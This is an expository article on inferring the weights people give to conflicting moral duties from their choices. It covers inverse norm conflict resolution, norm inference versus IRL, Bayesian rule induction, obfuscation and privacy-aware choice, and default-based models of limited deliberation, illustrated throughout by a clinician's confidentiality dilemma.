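4. In each state that the person visited, the observer computes the relative entropy of the observed policy from the noisy one. The total counts states more if the observed policy reaches them sooner and more often.
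5. The observer adjusts the weights to reduce this total, keeps them non-negative and summing to one, and returns to step 3.

Without the noise in step 3, the relative entropy could be infinite. The observer also could not tell which way to adjust the weights, because a small change in them usually leaves the best act unchanged.

In each state, the adjustment to a rule's weight is proportional to

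β × (violation cost the model predicts − violation cost observed)

This is the same comparison as in maximum-entropy IRL, with rule violations as the features. The formula is an approximation because it omits the weights' effect on the violation costs, but Kasenberg and Scheutz report that it works well in practice.

### The grid experiment

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the bottom left cell. It should spend as much time as possible in the "good" cell at the top left and avoid the "bad" cell between the start and the good cell. Each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions.

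Let w_1 be the weight of "always be in the good cell" and w_2 the weight of "never be in the bad cell". The agent's behavior changes only at certain ratios of w_2 to w_1, which divide the possible weights into four regimes. For each regime, Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of true weights and generated ten episodes of ten steps with their own planning algorithm. They then gave the method the two real rules and two distractors, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell".

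| Behavior | w_2 / w_1 | True w_1, w_2 | Estimated w_1, w_2 | Estimated distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| Goes through the center | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Goes round by the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Ignores the good cell | above 14 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

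In the first three regimes, the estimated weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, even in cells where the method had seen no demonstration. But the estimated weights could be far from the true ones. In the first regime, the demonstrator gave the two rules equal weight, but the method estimated one weight to be twice the other.

This should be expected of a demonstrator who always chooses the best act. If the two real rules are the only ones and their weights sum to one, any w_2 below about 0.65 leads the demonstrator straight through the bad cell. More episodes of the same kind would not narrow that range, because the demonstrator would keep making the same moves. The third regime is far more informative, since only values of w_2 between about 0.90 and 0.93 produce it. The precision of the estimate therefore depends mostly on how close the demonstrator's weights are to values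 at which the behavior changes.

To narrow a wide range, the observer needs an environment where behavior changes at a different ratio, just as a case with h = 3.5 would narrow the bounds on the clinician's weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learning agent could do this by posing new dilemmas to people, including dilemmas set in imaginary worlds with strange physical laws.

The estimate was worst in the fourth regime, where a distractor received a weight of 0.066 and the resulting policy was wrong in some states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their β of 150 was too low. The layout of the grid may also be a cause. The good cell is next to the bad one, so an agent that keeps well away from the bad cell also keeps away from the good one and can look as if it dislikes both.

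The distractors were also an easier test than they seem, because each was the exact opposite of a real rule. "Always be in the good cell" gives a penalty of one for every step outside the cell, and "never be in the good cell" gives the same penalty for every step inside it. The two penalties always add up to the same total, so only the difference between the two weights affects behavior. Since all the weights must sum to one, giving weight to both rules makes the model's choices less decisive, which makes the model a worse fit for a demonstrator who never errs. The search therefore tends to reduce one weight in each pair to zero. Rules that partly overlap, such as keeping confidences and respecting a patient's wishes, would be harder to separate.

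### When one slip counts as much as a habit

The second step of the method ignores how often the demonstrator performed each act. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so any act it performs must be among the best available. This was true in their experiment, where the demonstrator was their own planning algorithm, but it is rarely true of people.

The clinician whose weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 speaks in 88 per cent of cases at h = 5. Any long record will include both speech and silence at that level, so the observed policy gives each a probability of one half. The noisy policy matches this only if speaking and silence are equally bad, which would require a ratio of 5 to 1. A clinician who spoke in 999 cases out of 1,000 would have the same observed policy at that level.

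A longer record makes this worse. Eventually, the clinician will have both spoken and stayed silent at every level of harm. The observed policy then gives the two choices equal probability at every level, so it no longer shows that the clinician speaks more often as the harm grows.

The obvious remedy is to use the recorded frequencies in the second step, but the observer would also have to lower β. At β = 150, even the correct frequency of 88 per cent implies a ratio of about 4.9, because mistakes are almost impossible under the model and any variation in choices therefore implies near-indifference.

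### Measuring badness by duration

Violation cost measures how long a breach lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this measure is probably wrong for real moral norms and expect that others could replace it.

With this measure, the inferred weight depends heavily on how the observer words the rule. An immediate disclosure breaks the rule "never disclose the secret" once, which counts as 1. It breaks the rule "the secret must always be safe" at every step from then on, which counts as 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. The same choices would imply a weight ten times smaller for the second wording, although the clinician's concern for confidentiality is the same. The weights of two duties are comparable only if the observer has a good reason to count their breaches this way.

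Discounting adds a similar distortion. At a discount factor of 0.99, a breach 100 steps from now counts 0.37 times as much as one today. If someone breaks rule A today to avoid breaking rule B in 100 steps, the observer would conclude that B weighs at least 2.7 times as much as A. But if the person does not discount future wrongs, the choice shows only that B weighs at least as much as A. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future violations debatable, but they needed it to keep the total weight of violations in an endless sequence finite. The average weight per step is also finite, but a breach that eventually ends does not affect it.

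### Too many rules to compute

At every step, the agent decides which rules to ignore, choosing among 16 combinations if there are four rules and more than a million if there are 20. The number of combined states also multiplies, because each rule has its own machine. Running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of rules, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical for real systems. It might handle Ross's five or seven duties on a small problem, but not a full professional code.

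The observer must also supply the complete list of rules and know how likely each act is to lead to each outcome.

### Norm inference and inverse reinforcement learning

Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed a separate method in 2017, norm inference, for finding a rule the observer does not know. It searches for short LTL formulas that the demonstrator breaks much less than an agent acting at random would. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018), by Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, compares this approach with IRL.

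Their main example is a robot that cares for a sick person. The robot should give care if the person's last signal was consent, and withhold it if the last signal withdrew consent. Each signal arrives with a probability of 10 per cent per step, and the state does not record which one came last. Kasenberg and colleagues ran a standard IRL algorithm 500 times, each time on 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. In every trial, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, while a robot acting at random would be wrong about half the time.

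A defender of IRL would reply that the designers should have added the person's current wishes to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers can't know which past events matter until they know the rule, and that recording every past event would make the problem too large to solve. This is a good answer when the rule is unknown, but in inverse norm conflict resolution the observer already has the rules. IRL could therefore use the same combined states, which would give it the same record of past events.

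The experiment also tested only IRL on the consent task. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that norm inference could find the consent rule "in principle", since LTL can express it, but they say the search would take a long time. IRL's failure is therefore evidence that a reward function without memory can't represent consent, but not that norm inference works better in practice.

One experiment ran norm inference on a demonstrator that followed a reward function and had no rules. Each of the 50 trials gave every cell of a 4 × 4 grid a random reward. In many cases, an agent that followed the inferred rule earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. This is useful for imitation, but the method can mislead anyone who wants to know a person's duties, because it found rules where there were none.

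The advantage of explicit rules is clearer in new situations. A rule such as "stay silent until the patient consents" applies in any clinic where the observer can recognise disclosure and consent, whereas a reward function that assigns a number to each state of one clinic may have no meaning in another. In *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg (2018) planned to combine norm inference with weight estimation, so that an agent could learn several conflicting rules and their weights together.

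### Learning which rules are in force

Norm inference returns candidate formulas without assigning them probabilities. A Bayesian observer starts with a probability for each possible rule and revises it after every act. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) developed this approach for groups in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. In their "norm-augmented Markov games", several agents pursue their own rewards in a shared environment. Each agent assumes that the others mostly follow a common set of rules, so it treats an act against another agent's own interest as evidence of a rule.

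Suppose a learner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a rule against picking apples on other people's land. It then sees someone pass such an apple without picking it, which has a probability of 0.9 if the rule is in force and 0.3 if it is not, so the odds of the rule triple. After six such observations, the rule's probability is about 97 per cent. If the learner then sees someone take an apple, which has a probability of 0.1 with the rule and 0.7 without it, the odds are divided by seven and the probability falls to about 85 per cent. One violation therefore counts against the rule without cancelling the earlier evidence, whereas in inverse norm conflict resolution it would count as much as all the compliant acts together.

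Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world where agents gather apples and have to keep a river clean. One learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules, and considered 68 possible rules. After 300 steps, it had accepted an average of 83 per cent of the true rules with at least 95 per cent confidence, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were true. Earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error needed millions of steps.

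Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan traced some of the false rules to coincidence. The learner inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Other false rules were variants of true ones, since the learner evaluated each rule separately, even when accepting one made a similar one unnecessary. The learner also missed a real duty, which was for farmers to pay the cleaners in apples, giving it a probability of only about 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

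These probabilities measure belief in a rule, not its moral weight. The learner's 0.4 is the probability that farmers have a duty to pay, not how much that duty counts against others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set the cost of breaking each rule in advance, so their method does not infer weights. Inferring them would raise a new difficulty, because their formula calculates the penalty for a breach by multiplying the agent's belief in the rule by the cost of breaking it. Someone who is half sure of a rule with a cost of 10 therefore has the same reason to comply as someone who is certain of a rule with a cost of 5.

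### Later work and human choices

Kasenberg later measured the size of a violation by the number of items or people affected instead of its duration. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), a robot has a rule against leaving a shop with goods it has not paid for, and stealing two items counts as twice as bad as stealing one. This measure would also suit confidentiality, where betraying two patients at once is worse than betraying one. Each rule has a priority as well as a weight. Rules of different priority are in lexical order, and weights settle conflicts between rules of equal priority. An observer of such an agent would have to infer the priorities as well as the weights.

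More recent work focuses on obtaining the rules and their exceptions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes agents that learn norms from what people tell them. A norm is active when the facts of a situation logically imply the norm's context, and it covers any behavior that implies the behavior it names. A ban on disclosing patient information would therefore cover telling a patient's sister about a test result. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposes an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for suspending or restoring a norm in a given context. An observer who misses such an exception will misjudge the weights, just like one who misses a duty.

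Writing the rules in logic may also become easier. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could translate legal documents into formal rules, or check directly whether an act complies with a rule written in ordinary language.

The demonstrators in the experiments on inverse norm conflict resolution, norm inference and norm-augmented Markov games were all computer programs. People took part in the 2019 study, but only to rate the robot's explanations for clarity and trustworthiness. Testing weights estimated from people's choices would need a different measure of success, because nobody knows a person's true weights. An observer could fit the weights to half of a clinician's cases and predict the clinician's choices in the other half. A harder test would be to predict those choices when the conflict is between rules that had not clashed in any earlier case, since fixed weights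 should also apply there.

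## Decision-makers who hide their moral rules

The methods described so far treat each choice as an expression of the chooser's weights or rules, apart from random mistakes. But people who know that others are watching may choose acts that reveal as little as possible about their weights or rules. For example, a clinician whose colleagues disagree about confidentiality may want to hide their own view from all of them. Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021) model such choices, which they call obfuscation, in *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making*.

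A deceiver wants onlookers to believe in a particular false motive, whereas an obfuscator only wants them not to know the real one. Deception works only if the deceiver knows which motive the onlookers would approve of, and it fails if the onlookers disagree. Chorus and colleagues give the example of someone who has cheated on a partner and expects friends to judge what happens next. Confessing would put honesty first, and covering up the affair would put sparing the partner pain first. By doing neither, the person can claim to respect both principles.

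### Choosing the least revealing act

Suppose the clinician follows one of two rules, and the onlooker thinks they are equally likely. Three acts are available:

| Rule | Say nothing | Mention a risk in the family, without naming the patient | Tell the relative the patient's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep confidences | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Prevent harm | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

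The model then works in four steps:

1. The onlooker works out how probable each act is under each rule. A forbidden act has probability 0 and a required act has probability 1. If a rule permits L acts, each has probability 1/L, so the general warning has probability 1/2 under both rules.
2. The onlooker updates by Bayes's rule. After the general warning, each rule still has probability (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. After silence, "keep confidences" has probability 1.
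3. The entropy of this new belief measures the onlooker's remaining uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The general warning leaves −2 × 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, and each of the other acts leaves none.
4. The clinician picks the act with the highest entropy among those that the clinician's own rule allows.

A clinician who wants to hide their moral rule therefore gives the general warning under either rule. A clinician who isn't trying to hide it might do the same because the warning serves both duties.

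The act leaves a full bit of uncertainty only if it is equally probable under both rules. If the second rule required the general warning instead of merely permitting it, the warning would be twice as probable under that rule. The onlooker would then give that rule a probability of 2/3, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Sandorf, Chorus and van Cranenburgh explain in *An introduction to the obfuscatoR package* that the onlooker's belief after one act becomes the starting point for the next. After three such warnings, the rule's probability would be 8/9, leaving 0.50 bits.

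This entropy measures the onlooker's uncertainty about the rule, whereas maximum-entropy IRL maximises the entropy of the paths a person might take. Acting at random is therefore a poor way to hide a rule because, as Chorus and colleagues point out, an analyst who saw many random choices would be very confident that the person gives no weight to anything.

### The obfuscation game

Chorus and colleagues tested whether people can hide a rule when they have a reason to. They paired up 62 master's students, who took turns as decision-maker and onlooker. In each of ten rounds, both players saw a table of five rules and five acts. The decision-maker received a card with one of the rules, which always allowed three acts, and chose one of those three. The onlooker could then guess the rule or decline to.

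An onlooker who declined to guess earned 5 euros, a correct guess earned 10, and a wrong guess earned nothing. The decision-maker earned 10 euros if the onlooker declined and nothing if the onlooker guessed, even wrongly, so the decision-maker had no reason to mislead the onlooker. The researchers paid each student for two randomly drawn rounds, one in each role, plus 15 euros for taking part.

Guessing paid, on average, only if the onlooker's best guess was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In one of the rounds, the decision-maker's three options were:

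| Act | Rules that fit it | Chance that the best guess is right | Expected payment for guessing | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Three, each allowing three acts | 33% | €3.33 | 1.58 bits |
| A4 | Two that allow three acts, and one that requires A4 | 60% | €6.00 | 1.37 bits |
| A3 | One that allows three acts, and one that requires A3 | 75% | €7.50 | 0.81 bits |

The students hid their rules well. They picked the act with the highest entropy 59 per cent of the time and the act with the lowest only 9 per cent. Random choice would give 33 per cent for each. Onlookers guessed in only 51 of the 310 rounds and were right 19 times, so they earned an average of about 3.70 euros per guess, less than the 5 euros they could have had for certain. Their reluctance to guess is weaker evidence of good hiding, since a cautious person might take the certain 5 euros even when guessing pays more on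 average.

Chorus and colleagues also looked for simple methods the students might have used. One is to choose the act that fits the most rules. About 90 per cent of choices agreed with this method, but in eight of the ten rounds it left two acts tied, as it does for A2 and A4. A more careful method adds up, across all the rules that fit an act, the number of acts each rule allows. This gives 9 for A2, 7 for A4 and 4 for A3. When the simple method left a tie, students chose the act favoured by the careful method 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

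The careful method picked the highest-entropy act in every round, so the students' success doesn't show that they calculated anything like entropy. In statistical models, entropy predicted their choices somewhat better than either count did. The students were taking a course on choice modelling, and their rules had no moral content. Since the researchers paid them to hide their rules, the game tested whether people can conceal a rule, not how often they do so when duties conflict.

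### Taking the choices at face value

The same model applies to people who weigh several considerations instead of following one rule. Chorus and colleagues imagine a politician who must vote for one of three tourism plans. One plan scores 3 for the economy and 0 for nature, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 1.5 on both. Onlookers think the politician could give each consideration a weight of 0, 1 or 2, and they consider all nine combinations equally likely.

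The politician's true weights are 2 for the economy and 1 for nature, so the economic plan is worth 6 and the compromise 4.5. But the compromise leaves onlookers with 2.94 bits of uncertainty, compared with 2.57 for the economic plan. If the politician votes for the compromise to hide these weights, onlookers who assume the vote is sincere remain very uncertain, but they raise the probability they give to a false conclusion, that the two weights are equal, from 33 to 56 per cent.

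Concealment can also distort the weights that an observer estimates from many choices. Take the clinician whose weights for confidentiality and harm have a ratio of 3, with β = 4. Colleagues think the ratio is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Speaking and silence leave them with different amounts of uncertainty, depending on the harm h. Suppose that the wish to hide adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever act leaves more:

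| Harm | Bits left after silence | Bits left after speaking | Speaks, without hiding | Speaks, when hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 12% | 5% |
| h = 2 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 27% | 50% |
| h = 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 88% | 95% |

An observer who ignored the hiding and had only the cases at h = 2 and h = 5 would find log-odds of 0 and 3. The line through these points crosses zero at h = 2, so the observer would infer a ratio of 2 instead of 3. The cases at h = 1 would reveal the problem, because the line predicts that the clinician speaks in 27 per cent of them, and the true figure is 5 per cent.

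An observer who allows for hiding can add a third unknown, the effect of hiding on the log-odds. Three levels of harm then give three equations, whose only solution has a ratio of 3 and a hiding effect of 1. The observer can distinguish hiding from a heavier duty of confidentiality because hiding favours silence at h = 1 and speaking at the other levels, while a heavier duty would favour silence at every level.

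Chorus and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger simulation with 10,000 choices among three options. When the analyst ignored concealment, the estimated weights were wrong, and the error grew as people's wish to hide grew stronger. When the analyst allowed for concealment without knowing its strength, the estimates of both the weights and the concealment were accurate, though less precise when people hid more. But the analyst knew what the simulated people believed about the onlooker, including what they thought the onlooker initially believed and how the onlooker would update those beliefs. Someone studying real clinicians would have to guess all of this.

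### When any choice fits any ranking

Chorus and colleagues model the wish to hide with a single number, whose effect depends only on how uncertain the onlooker remains. But people may mind some conclusions about themselves much more than others. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) allow for this in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* and prove that an observer can then learn nothing about how a person ranks the options apart from privacy concerns.

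In their setting, a person picks one option from each of several menus. The person expects the observer to conclude that the chosen option ranks above everything else on the menu, and cares about both the option and these conclusions. Cummings and colleagues make two assumptions about what the person wants:

- Preferences are monotone: with the option held fixed, the person would rather have the observer draw only some of a set of conclusions than all of them.
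- Preferences are separable: the person has an underlying ranking of the options, which stays the same whatever the observer concludes.

These assumptions rule out nothing, although they seem demanding. For any record with one choice per menu and any strict ranking of the options, some monotone and separable preferences fit both.

In the clinician's case, speaking reveals that the clinician ranks speaking above silence, and silence reveals the opposite. Neither conclusion includes the other, so monotonicity doesn't determine which the clinician would rather reveal. Separability would matter only if both acts revealed the same thing, which they never do. A clinician who always speaks might therefore rank silence first but hate to be known as someone who lets relatives come to harm.

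The result also undermines the consistency tests. In a lecture with the same title, Cummings (2014) describes Alice, who prefers a disposable camera to a simple digital one, and a simple digital one to an advanced one. She picks the disposable camera when the only alternative is the simple digital one. When the advanced one is also available, she switches to the simple digital camera, because she doesn't want anyone to think she would choose a disposable camera over an advanced one. No fixed ranking of the cameras can explain both choices without also taking her wish for privacy into account.

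Cummings and colleagues show that the result holds even if the observer designs the menus, and even if the person expects the observer to account for a possible wish for privacy. Some explanations can still be more plausible than others. Some records would fit a given ranking only if the person had a different and rather strange worry about each menu. An observer may reasonably consider this unlikely, but that judgement doesn't come from the choices.

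### What would make inference possible again

One remedy is to make a stronger assumption about privacy. Cummings and colleagues propose an additive model, in which a person who chooses x gets a benefit u(x) minus a separate penalty v(x, y) for each rejected option y, because the choice reveals that x ranks above y.

Some choices contradict this model. Suppose adding y to a menu makes someone switch from z to x. Since x was already available, the penalty for revealing a preference for z over y must be larger than the penalty for revealing a preference for x over y. Now suppose adding y also makes the person switch from x to w when the other options are x and w, and from w to z when they are w and z. Then the penalty for choosing z over y must be larger than the penalty for choosing x, which must be larger than the penalty for choosing w, which must be larger than the penalty for choosing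 z. This is impossible.

For a duty conflict with only two acts, however, the additive model doesn't help. The clinician speaks if

u(speak) − v(speak, silent) > u(silent) − v(silent, speak)

For any two benefits, some pair of penalties makes this true and another makes it false. An observer would therefore need menus of different sizes, or a limit on the size of the penalties.

If hiding has a limited value, choices that sacrifice one duty for another again provide evidence of how the decision-maker weighs them. Suppose an observer has good reason to think that hiding is worth no more to the clinician than preventing one unit of harm. Silence at h = 2 then shows that confidentiality weighs at least as much as one unit of harm, and speaking at h = 5 shows that it weighs at most six times as much. Without hiding, the bounds would be 2 and 5. This allowance for hiding matters less at higher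 stakes, since silence at h = 50 would still imply a ratio of at least 49. The theorem of Cummings and colleagues does not limit the value of hiding, so raising the stakes helps only if the observer has other evidence of a limit.

The observer can also choose which acts to offer. TU Delft's summary of an earlier talk by Chorus mentions designing sets of options so that choices reveal as much as possible. In the example with two rules, removing the general warning would leave only acts that identify the clinician's rule. This works unless the clinician is willing to break the rule to hide it.

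The most direct remedy is to study choices that people believe nobody is observing, since the theorem applies only to people who know about the observer. Cummings and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why companies and intelligence agencies dislike discussing their monitoring. However, Hong, Tirole and Zhang find, in a model and a laboratory experiment, that moral behavior in public prompts more selfish behavior in private. If someone has just behaved well in front of others, their next private choice may therefore understate how much a duty usually matters to them. People may also hide their motives from their own conscience to avoid feeling guilty, as TU Delft's summary notes, so even private choices may conceal those motives.

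## How limited deliberation changes the inferred weights

Even a clinician who is not trying to hide their moral weights may make choices that misrepresent them, because working out what each act would achieve takes time and attention. Someone short of both tends to do whatever they would have done without thinking. One way to model this is to assume that the decision-maker has a default policy, which they would follow without deliberating about the case, and that departing from it takes effort.

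### Paying to depart from a default

Let q be the default policy and p the policy after deliberation. The model measures the size of the departure by the relative entropy of p from q, and charges 1/β for each unit. The decision-maker chooses the p that maximises

(average value under p) − (1/β) × (relative entropy of p from q)

With both terms written as sums over the available acts, this equals

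−(1/β) × sum of p × ln[p / (q × exp(β × V))]

Let Z be the sum of q × exp(β × V) over all the acts, and let p* be the policy that gives each act the probability q × exp(β × V) / Z. The expression then becomes

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × (relative entropy of p from p*)

The first term is the same whatever p is. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is p = p*:

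P(act) = q(act) × exp(β × V(act)) / Z

With two acts, Z cancels and the log-odds have a simple form:

log-odds of speaking = default log-odds + β × [V(speak) − V(silent)]

If the default gives both acts the same probability, its log-odds are zero and the model reduces to the usual noisy choice rule. That rule therefore assumes that a clinician who didn't think at all would be equally likely to choose either act. Few clinicians would be, since their training and ward routine both favour silence.

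### The clinician under time pressure

Suppose β × w_C is 2 and β × w_H is 1, so confidentiality weighs twice as much as a unit of harm. Without deliberation, the clinician's log-odds of speaking are −1, which means speaking 27 per cent of the time. After deliberation, the log-odds are

−1 + h − 2 = h − 3

An observer who assumes no default would infer a ratio of 3, because the odds are even at h = 3, but the true ratio is 2. The clinician in the earlier examples, who had a ratio of 3 and no default, would make the same choices.

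Now suppose that time pressure halves β and changes nothing else. The log-odds become −1 + 0.5h − 1, or 0.5h − 2, and the inferred ratio rises to 4. The table adds two more levels of β:

| β compared with usual | Log-odds of speaking | Speaks at h = 1 | Speaks at h = 2 | Speaks at h = 5 | Inferred ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2h − 5 | 5% | 27% | 99% | 2.5 |
| Usual | h − 3 | 12% | 27% | 88% | 3 |
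| Half | 0.5h − 2 | 18% | 27% | 62% | 4 |
| A quarter | 0.25h − 1.5 | 22% | 27% | 44% | 6 |

In general,

inferred ratio = w_C / w_H − (default log-odds) / (β × w_H)

The second term is the observer's mistake. It shrinks as the clinician deliberates more and grows without limit as β approaches zero. A very hurried clinician would speak at about the default rate however large the harm, and an observer might infer that the clinician gives confidentiality enormous weight. The observer can also underestimate that weight. If the default log-odds were +1, the inferred ratio would be 1 at the usual β and 0 at half of it, which would imply that the clinician gives confidentiality no weight.

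Without a default, time pressure would make the clinician's choices noisier but leave the switching point at the same level of harm. A shift is therefore evidence of a default, unless the pressure also changed the weights. In this example the weights never change, so researchers who found that hurried clinicians tolerate more harm before speaking would be wrong to conclude that intuition gives confidentiality more weight than reflection does.

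### Separating the default from the weights

Observing the clinician at more levels of harm would not reveal the default. Harm affects only the slope of the line, and the intercept of −3 is the default log-odds minus β × w_C. Many pairs of numbers give that intercept, but they predict different switching points once something else changes:

| Default log-odds | β × w_C | Switching point, usual β | Switching point, half β | Switching point, two confidences at stake |
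|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Based on the last column, the simplest manipulation is to vary the size of the breach. Breaking two equal confidences doubles the moral weight of the breach but adds the default only once. In the middle row, the switching point moves from 3 to 5, and the difference of 2 is the true ratio. This works only if the second confidence weighs as much as the first and the default stays the same. A clinician whose training included special warnings about family records, for example, might have a stronger default when several people's secrets are at stake.

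An observer can also vary the time available. In the earlier table, the clinician speaks in 27 per cent of cases at h = 2 whatever the level of β. The two duties balance at that level of harm, so deliberation gives the clinician no reason to leave the default. If the observer plots the log-odds of speaking against harm, with one line for each level of time pressure, all the lines cross at this point. Its position on the harm scale is the true ratio, and its height is the default log-odds. Two levels of time pressure are enough to find the crossing, and a third provides a test because its line should pass through the same point. If it doesn't, the pressure has probably changed something besides β. For example, a hurried clinician may not have time to realise how ill the relative could become.

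Changing the default itself is less informative. Suppose the clinic's software sends the relative a warning letter unless the clinician cancels it, and this moves the default log-odds from −1 to +1. The switching point falls from 3 to 1. The observer learns that the two defaults differ by 2 in log-odds, but not the value of either. If the observer had reason to think that the defaults were equally strong in opposite directions, they could infer that the true ratio is 2, halfway between the two switching points.

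### Deontology as the default

In *The geometry of moral decision making*, Friedrich (2025) interprets the model in moral terms, calling the average value of the acts "utilitarian" and the penalty for departing from the default "deontic". Deontology is the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences. On his reading, norms set the default, and β determines how far utility moves the decision-maker away from it.

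The default probability can represent both overridable and absolute duties. If the default probability of speaking is one in a million, the default log-odds are about −13.8, and the clinician in the example would switch at a harm of about 15.8. If the default probability is exactly zero, any policy that includes speaking has infinite relative entropy, so no harm is large enough to make the clinician switch. Friedrich uses a default probability of zero to exclude acts that a moral or legal rule forbids altogether.

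He argues that neither utilitarian nor deontological considerations can determine β, so a third party such as the legislature has to set an acceptable range. In his legal example, an authority may restrict a citizen's rights for the public good. His cost function assigns a larger penalty to restricting a right that the citizen was more likely to use. In one illustration, restricting right A is worth 7 to the public and restricting right B is worth 5, and the citizen would choose them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. The net benefits are then about 7 − 1.95/β for A and 5 − 0.69/β for B. The authority therefore restricts A when β is above about 0.63, B when β is between about 0.14 and 0.63, and neither when β is lower. An observer who saw the authority switch from A to B might think that its view of the public good had changed, although only β had changed.

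Friedrich's interpretation assumes that duties come before deliberation and consequences enter during it. He cites brain-imaging research by Greene and colleagues in support. But a clinician could reach a strict view of confidentiality through long reflection, or tell relatives everything out of habit. The table of switching points shows how to test the assumption for a particular person. Halving β moves the switching point from 3 to 6 if confidentiality acts entirely through the default, but leaves it at 3 if confidentiality acts entirely through deliberation.

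It is not obvious that the observer should discount the default, even when it accounts for much of the clinician's silence. A clinician may have decided years ago to be discreet and practised until it needed no thought. The default then expresses a moral commitment, and a ratio that leaves it out understates how much confidentiality matters to that person. A clinician who stays silent because the disclosure form is hard to find could have the same default log-odds without any such commitment.

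If the default were observed directly, for instance by giving the clinician almost no time, it could be subtracted from the log-odds after deliberation. At h = 5, the log-odds rise from −1 by default to 2 after deliberation, so β times the difference in value is 3. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, shows that even a known default leaves the absolute values undetermined, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

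Ortega also considers the special case in which the deliberated policy is exactly a Bayesian update of the default. A rise of 3 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, so whatever the clinician took into account while deliberating is then about 20 times as probable when the clinician speaks as when the clinician stays silent. The apparent difference in value then measures the strength of evidence and need not show how much the clinician cares about either duty. Ortega calls his assumptions deliberately strong, and the usual model does not require them, but the same shift in choices fits both accounts.

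### Rules as cheap procedures

So far, the clinician has weighed the duties in every case, though sometimes only briefly. Some psychologists think that people often don't weigh them at all. Gerd Gigerenzer's account of "moral satisficing" (2010) builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time look for an option that is good enough. In Friedrich's summary, Gigerenzer holds that moral behavior comes from pragmatic social heuristics that depend on the environment as well as the mind. In one of Gigerenzer's examples, many more people are potential organ donors in countries where they have to opt out than in countries where they have to opt in. Someone who leaves the default in place would behave differently in the two kinds of country while caring equally about donation in both.

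A satisficing clinician might consider silence first and accept it if the harm h is no more than 3. An observer would infer a ratio of 3, although the clinician has never compared harm with confidentiality. Now suppose a colleague suggests speaking before the clinician has considered silence, and the clinician finds a single breach acceptable. The clinician then speaks even at h = 1, and the inferred ratio falls to 1 or less. The clinician's standards are the same in both cases, but the options came up in a different order. An observer can therefore test for satisficing by varying the order.

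Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, offer a broader theory of why people use such shortcuts. They start from the idea that the best moral judgement is the one that everybody affected would agree to after bargaining. Actual bargaining is usually too slow, so people use cheaper procedures that approximate its result. For the clinician, these might be, from the most to the least demanding:

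- discussing the case with the patient and the relative until they agree
- imagining what the two of them would agree to
- predicting the consequences and applying weights that people have already agreed on
- following a rule such as "never disclose without consent".

Following the rule takes the least effort because it requires no thought about the bargain or the consequences. Levine and colleagues predict that people will use more demanding procedures when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain personally from renegotiating.

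If they are right, the point at which a person changes course may show when that person starts to think. Suppose the clinician's weights are w_C = 2 and w_H = 1, and weighing the duties takes 2 units of effort. A clinician who follows the rule stays silent. One who weighs the duties speaks whenever the harm, h, is above 2, for a gain of h − 2, which is worth the effort only when h is above 4. The clinician therefore stays silent up to 4 and speaks beyond it, and the observer infers a ratio of 4 instead of 2. The clinician cannot know the exact gain before weighing the duties, so in practice the decision to think would probably depend on a rough cue, such as the name of the disease.

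An unfamiliar case could show whether a clinician follows a rule in routine cases or weighs the duties every time. At h = 3, the rule-following clinician stays silent in a routine case but might weigh the duties and speak in a case that the rule doesn't clearly cover. A clinician who weighed every case would act the same way in both. The observer would still have to check that the unfamiliar setting hadn't changed the clinician's beliefs about the harm.

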